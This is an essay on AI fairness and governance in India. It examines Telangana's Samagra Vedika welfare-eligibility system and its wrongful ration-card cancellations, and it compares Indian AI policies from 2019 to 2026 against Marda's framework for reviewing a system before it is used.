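Sambasivan and colleagues looked beyond policing in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). They interviewed 36 researchers and activists who worked with marginalised communities, and observed AI systems in use in India. They found that data about people in India is often unreliable for social and economic reasons. Like Aneja, Google researchers quoted in Context's *Racist, sexist, casteist* warned that people without internet access, about half the population, may be missing from datasets.

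More data does not necessarily help. *Context* describes mobile apps that use people's ratings to warn of unsafe areas. The mostly middle-class users tend to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as dangerous, which could bring more police to those areas even if nobody has committed a crime there.

Sambasivan and colleagues concluded that adapting model fairness to Indian conditions could, by itself, be "window dressing", because the models are so distant from oppressed communities. Model fairness means adjusting a system so that its results or errors are similar across groups. In Delhi, a developer might adjust a crime model until it was equally accurate in rich and poor neighbourhoods, but that would not restore the calls that staff had dismissed or misplaced.

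The Delhi case supports Marda's decision to examine data and application as well as the model. It also shows the danger of dividing responsibility by stage. Similar prejudices affected how call takers recorded crime and how officers read the maps, so separate teams might correct the address database and redesign the map without dealing with police attitudes. Sambasivan and colleagues wanted to give affected communities more power over AI, a goal that does not belong to any one stage.

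The interviewees, researchers and activists who work with marginalised groups, are well placed to notice harm but have less reason to notice systems that work well, and 36 interviews cannot establish how often systems fail. Evidence from a system that has already made decisions about a very large number of people helps to answer that question.

### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

The southern state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to judge who is eligible for welfare. It combines each person's records from several government sources, including records of assets such as cars. The state police originally used it to identify criminals, according to the Pulitzer Center. Officials later used it to check holders of ration cards, which entitle poor households to subsidised food.

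To combine the records, the system has to work out which entries refer to the same person, which is difficult when many people have similar names. In one case, it confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller and the late husband of a woman named Bee, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. This made Bee's household appear too rich for subsidised food, and officials accepted the result.

Several decisions contributed to this mistake. At the data stage, the names in the records did not identify people reliably. At the model stage, the developers had to decide how closely two entries must agree to count as a match. A looser standard finds more hidden assets but also attributes more cars to people who do not own them. At the application stage, officials took away a family's food without first checking whether it owned a car.

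Officials could overrule the system only if they supplied reasons and evidence, but they could accept its prediction without giving any. This gave officials with many cases and little time a strong incentive to agree with the software, so human review was a weaker safeguard than the formal power to overrule implied.

The number of people affected is large but uncertain. From 2014 to 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to the Pulitzer Center. These figures include correct cancellations and rejections. Some of the cancellations may also not have involved Samagra Vedika, since The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) dates the system's deletions from 2016. The South First writes that the system excluded thousands of legitimate beneficiaries.

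The state government initially claimed that everyone it had removed was a fraudulent claimant. The number of cancelled cards does not measure fraud, however, because it also counts any cards that were wrongly cancelled. There is still a case for checking eligibility. In 2025 Supreme Court judges questioned whether subsidies were reaching people who did not deserve them, and one said the ration card had become a "popularity card", The Hitavada reported in *Subsidy should reach genuine*.

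Telangana's ration card cancellations reached the Supreme Court in April 2022. The petitioners' lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, called cancellation without notice an "act of extreme cruelty". According to The Siasat Daily's *Supreme Court expresses displeasure over Telangana govt’s cancelling 19 lakh ration cards*, the state's lawyer answered that people could apply again. This left families who had just lost their food subsidy to correct the state's mistakes. A new application could also fail for the same reason if nobody corrected the data match.

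The judges ordered field checks of all the ration cards that Telangana had cancelled under a 2016 directive from the central government. They noted that officials had considered 17 criteria before cancelling the cards. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reports 2.1 million cancelled cards, while The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* reports over 1.9 million. As in the invented welfare example, visits could have caught many wrong flags before anyone lost a benefit, but Telangana had to make them years after it had stopped the food.

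Bee and at least four other women also went to the state's High Court. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that the court found two of the petitioners eligible in November 2023, but that they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. Posidex Technologies, the company that runs Samagra Vedika, did not answer the reporters' questions. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) argues that buying such systems from private companies makes it harder for journalists and civil society to investigate them, and leaves the people affected in a "bureaucratic maze".

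In January 2024 Telangana invited applications for new ration cards and, according to The South First, processed them with the same technology. Families whose cards the state had wrongly cancelled could therefore face the same system again when they followed the government's advice to reapply.

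## How Indian policy from 2019 to 2026 measures up

Telangana had to look for ration cards it had wrongly cancelled years earlier. In her 2018 article, Marda asks officials to examine a system's limits before they use it, while they can still change its purpose or drop it. Later Indian policy meets that standard if it requires officials to carry out this early examination.

In June 2019 Daly, Marda and six colleagues surveyed AI ethics and governance in several countries. They concluded that India's Task Force report and National Strategy mentioned ethics but did not "meaningfully engage" with fundamental rights, fairness, inclusion or the limits of data-driven decisions. The government had not yet published any ethical principles for AI, but they expected it to do so soon. Because Marda was a co-author, the survey's criticism restates her argument and doesn't independently confirm it. The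 survey cites a 2018 work by Marda only for its account of the programmes behind India's AI plans.

### Tamil Nadu's scorecard

The southern state of Tamil Nadu acted before the national government. Under the *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020*, issued that September, officials are to evaluate every AI system before the public encounters it. The policy applies to all bodies the state owns, controls or funds, and to its joint ventures.

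Officials score a system on seven criteria, including the diversity of its training data, its fairness, how easily someone can audit its decisions, and how well it works for disadvantaged groups. At first, each criterion gets a 1 or a 0. Officials may ignore criteria that are irrelevant to a particular use, such as diversity in software that identifies crop pests. The state can reject or recall a system that scores badly. It also encourages departments to repeat the scoring at least every six months, because a system may change as it learns.

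Among the Indian policies considered here, this one comes closest to what Marda asked for. Its criteria touch all three stages, and the state can refuse a system, a power that Marda's framework doesn't give to anybody. However, a score of 1 or 0 hides how serious a problem is. The invented welfare software, which wrongly flagged poorly recorded households twice as often as others, could pass or fail on fairness depending on where officials set the pass mark. FSFTN's *Comments on AI Policy 2020*, from a free software group in the state, criticised the policy for leaving the pass marks and the quality of the test data unclear. The state planned to store the scores on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, but this would preserve wrong scores too.

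The scoring also starts late, because a department consults the state's technology centre when it is about to buy a system and has probably settled on the system's purpose. According to the Government of India, the scoring continues under a 2024 order, along with guidance on procurement and a monitoring committee. The policy's value depends on how often officials have used it to reject or change something.

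### NITI Aayog's principles

NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1*, published in February 2021, set out seven national principles. AI systems should be safe and reliable, treat people equally, include everyone without discriminating, keep personal data private and secure, be open to scrutiny, have someone who answers for them, and uphold positive human values. NITI Aayog derived the principles from India's constitution and laws. It also listed wrongful exclusion from services or benefits, the harm that Samagra Vedika caused, as a separate risk.

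That August, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) set out how to apply the principles. It explained that software can pick up accidental patterns in its data, do well in tests and then make significant errors in use. It also warned that a highly accurate system may do badly on other measures and so deprive people of services the state guarantees, as the hypothetical welfare software did.

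Daly and colleagues had found this engagement with technical limits missing two years earlier. Satish and Syal also cited Sambasivan and colleagues' study of distortions in Indian data, so research on Indian conditions had begun to reach NITI Aayog.

Satish and Syal's main proposal was to regulate AI in proportion to its potential for harm. Officials would assess the whole system, including the people who operate it, from the design phase onwards. If the risks were unclear, they would test the system under controlled conditions. Public bodies would have to require responsible practices from their suppliers, and an expert committee could examine complex projects. The people using a system would learn its limitations so that they knew when to intervene. Satish and Syal also proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology whose members would include civil society groups, as Marda had wanted.

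If ministries had adopted all of this as rules, they would have met much of Marda's demand. But the principles are non-binding, and the proposed council could only advise. Satish and Syal also worried about slowing procurement, which they already considered inefficient, and warned that more layers of regulation could be counterproductive. That concern is reasonable when it comes to paperwork, but a department needs time to check a sample of households by hand, and a procurement process designed to avoid delay may not allow it.

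NITI Aayog's goal had changed less than its understanding of the risks. It still wanted government to drive the adoption of AI in social services, and it treated people's lack of trust as an obstacle. Under Marda's approach, the distrust might be justified, and the department might need to choose a different goal.

### The data protection law

Unlike the principles, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) is binding. It covers public and private organisations that process digital personal data, with large exceptions for the state. The Act lets the government bring its provisions into force on different dates, and the government has done so slowly.

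The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* in November 2025. The provisions setting up a Data Protection Board took effect at once, and those for consent managers, which help people give and withdraw consent, were due a year later. Most of the others start after eighteen months. Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* gives that date as 13 May 2027 and lists people's rights over their data, security safeguards and processing by the state among the provisions that start then. At the end of 2026, a family harmed by an error in a government database therefore cannot yet use the rights over their data.

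The Act mainly regulates the data stage, with duties such as keeping data accurate and erasing it when it is no longer needed. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the law is not specific to AI and creates no separate system for approving or auditing AI. The Act may not cover some predictions. For example, Delhi's crime maps draw on emergency calls that contain personal data, but a forecast that a street corner is dangerous may not contain any.

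Rule 13 goes further for "Significant Data Fiduciaries", the large data holders that the government singles out for extra duties. They must carry out annual impact assessments and audits and verify the safety of their algorithmic tools, according to LatestLY's *Govt notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*. These duties could cover the model and application stages. But the rule, reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Rule 13*, also starts in May 2027, and its twelve-month assessment cycle begins when the government designates an organisation. A system launched just after one assessment could run for most of a year before the next. The duty to verify algorithmic tools might close this gap if the Data Protection Board interprets it as requiring tests before use.

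The exemptions matter most for the police. Section 17(2) lets the central government exempt any state body from the whole Act on grounds that include security and public order (Indian Kanoon, *Section 17(2) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023). *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ELP, calls the result a "regulatory vacuum" for people whose data an exempt body holds. They would have no rights under the Act, and the Board would have no jurisdiction, but they could still go to court under the 2017 privacy ruling.

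Welfare departments have narrower exemptions. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* (2023) notes that the bill let the state process data for benefits and services without consent. Losing the consent requirement may matter little to a family that depends on subsidised food, because it can hardly refuse consent. The state is also exempt from some duties to erase data. A further exemption covers requests to correct data, but according to DPDP Wiki, it does not apply when the state uses the data to make a decision about the person. This limit may help someone whose land record is wrong. It would help Bee less, because her late husband's record and the car owner's record could both have been correct, and the mistake was to treat the two men as one.

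The new rules also made government less open in one respect, because an amendment to the Right to Information Act took effect when MeitY issued them. The amendment bars the release of personal information about public officials even when release would serve the public interest, according to Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025). A researcher could still ask for a system's error rate, but may find it harder to learn which official approved the system.

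### The 2025 Guidelines

MeitY released its general AI policy, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, in the same month as the data protection rules. A committee drafted the guidelines after the ministry had received more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier version, including some from think tanks and individuals. The process was much more open than in 2018. The committee consisted mostly of officials and technology policy specialists, and no member had a listed affiliation with a group representing welfare recipients or other people whom public systems assess.

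The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance. They are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Innovation over restraint means that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal.

The third principle applies only when other things are equal. They are not equal if a wrong flag leaves a family without food, and an official could then cite the people-first principle for holding back. The principle and Marda disagree when nobody knows how often a system makes mistakes. The principle then gives officials a reason to proceed, whereas Marda would have them find out the error rate first.

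MeitY acknowledges that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases, manage the risks or oversee how their departments use the systems. This directly supports Marda's concern. The committee recommended training, which would help, but did not recommend that departments wait to buy high-risk systems until their staff could evaluate them.

The committee also wanted a risk framework for India based on evidence of actual harm. To gather it, the committee proposed a national database where organisations and individuals could report AI incidents. Organisations could report their own failures without fear of penalties, and regulators would learn which problems were common. Such evidence is valuable, and India has little of it. But if officials rely on it to decide which systems need safeguards, some people must be harmed first. Many incidents would also go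 unreported, because a family whose ration card disappears may not know that software was involved.

An appendix to the Guidelines matches examples of AI harm to existing laws. The examples include deepfakes, misleading advertisements, copyright, biased hiring and stock market manipulation, but not a government department wrongly stopping a benefit or a police force relying on a faulty forecast. Although the list is only illustrative, it reflects the attention the Guidelines give to companies. Their practical advice is also addressed to industry and regulators.

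None of this advice is binding, though in principle it covers all three stages by including representative data, tests for bias and human oversight. The AI Safety Institute, which dates from January 2025, could test systems, draft standards and advise regulators. The committee did not propose letting it block a system or requiring departments to submit their systems for testing. The committee also wanted a new AI Governance Group to coordinate the ministries, advised by a committee of experts. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) still described these bodies as recommendations.

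### Whether India needs binding rules

The government deliberately avoided a general AI law. When MeitY released the Guidelines, its secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government had consciously chosen not to introduce prescriptive regulation at this stage (AZB & Partners, *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025).

MeitY's committee argued that existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime cover many of AI's risks, if authorities enforce them. It preferred to leave AI to each sector's regulators, who know how banks or hospitals work, and to fill particular gaps by amending the law. Voluntary standards can change quickly, and experience with them would show which ones to make compulsory. The committee also feared that approvals and licences would burden a young industry.

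The case for relying on existing law is stronger for government agencies than the Guidelines suggest. Satish and Syal noted that Indian administrative authorities must give clear and explicit reasons for their orders, and thought that automating judicial or similar decisions would probably require explainable AI. A department cannot avoid such duties by buying software. The Supreme Court was also able to order field checks in Telangana without an AI law.

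But lawsuits come after the harm, as in Telangana. The possibility of a lawsuit would lead officials to test a system beforehand only if they thought a suit was likely, and poor families seldom sue.

Critics therefore want duties that apply earlier. Jai Vipra found in 2025 that India had no algorithmic accountability law. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reported that India still had no AI regulator and no AI-specific powers. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) argues that governments in general should be held to a higher standard than companies. It recommends public registers of the algorithms governments use, disclosure of decisions made with AI, and accessible ways to challenge those decisions. It found independent oversight bodies in only 29 countries, so India's position is common.

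Voluntary measures are also a poor fit for public agencies. MeitY's committee suggested encouraging companies to adopt them through certificates, public recognition, access to regulatory trials and investment. It also relied on competitors and civil society to notice violations. A ration office has no competitors, so its applicants cannot go elsewhere. Its reputation may suffer if journalists expose a bad system, but they can do that only if they know the system exists.

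The government imposes binding rules on AI when it considers a harm urgent. In 2026 it amended its internet rules to make online platforms label and take down certain AI-generated content. This weakens the argument that the technology is too new for legal duties. An equally narrow rule for welfare systems might require a department to measure errors on a sample of cases and publish the results before it lets software affect anyone's benefits. Of the start-ups that MeitY wants to protect, the rule would affect only those that sell to these departments. But it would delay some useful systems, and officials might treat the test as a formality.

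### General-purpose models

Marda's framework suits a system built for a particular task. But a company trains a general-purpose model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, on a vast range of material before anyone has decided how a particular agency will use it. The same model may later translate letters, write software and advise farmers.

Early Indian policy did not deal with general-purpose models. Daly and colleagues limited their 2019 survey to "narrow" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, and NITI Aayog did the same in 2021. MeitY's Guidelines do cover general-purpose models, but the government's stated approach is to regulate the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology.

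This approach is practical because a few companies, most of them foreign, control the strongest models. An Indian department can do little about how those models were trained, but it can decide what to use them for. If it controls only the application stage, however, it has to rely on what the supplier says about the other two stages. For example, Tamil Nadu's policy asks for a certificate showing that a system's training data were diverse, and a company that keeps its data secret may be unable or unwilling to provide one. The state would then have to reject the model or overlook the requirement.

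The department has more control than this suggests, because it makes some choices about data and modelling itself. Suppose it wants a general-purpose model to summarise letters from people appealing against the loss of a benefit. It decides which records to give the model, what instructions to write, and whether the model should pass unclear letters to an official. It can also test the model by having officials read old letters and compare them with the summaries. In an invented trial of 500 letters, the model leaves out an important fact in 4% of cases overall, but the rate is 2% for typed letters (8 of 400) and 12% for handwritten ones (12 of 100). The department could then have officials read all handwritten appeals, even if it knew nothing about how the company trained the model.

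The trial would not explain why the model fails, or reveal problems that don't appear in the 500 letters. Its results could also become outdated if the company replaced the model. Repeating the test every six months, as Tamil Nadu suggests, might be too slow. A contract could require the company to announce changes and keep the old version available until the department had tested the new one, but a small department may lack the bargaining power to get these terms.

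MeitY's committee made proposals that would help with the earlier stages. It wanted developers to disclose more about how they build their systems and who supplies the data, and it recommended shared Indian datasets for testing fairness. Government support for Indian models could also help. By August 2025 the government was backing four start-ups to build such models and offering more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates. An Indian developer might be more willing to show officials its training data, but only if they made this a condition of support. The data could still be unrepresentative, since Indian records have many of the gaps that Marda and others described.

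Marda wanted officials to ask first whether a proposed use makes sense at all, and general-purpose models also make that question easier to skip. In 2018 a department usually had to define a problem before it could commission software. With a general-purpose model, it can buy access first and look for uses later, and an employee may start a new use by typing an instruction. A review at the time of purchase would miss most of these uses. To apply Marda's framework, the department would need to review each new use that affects people's rights or benefits.
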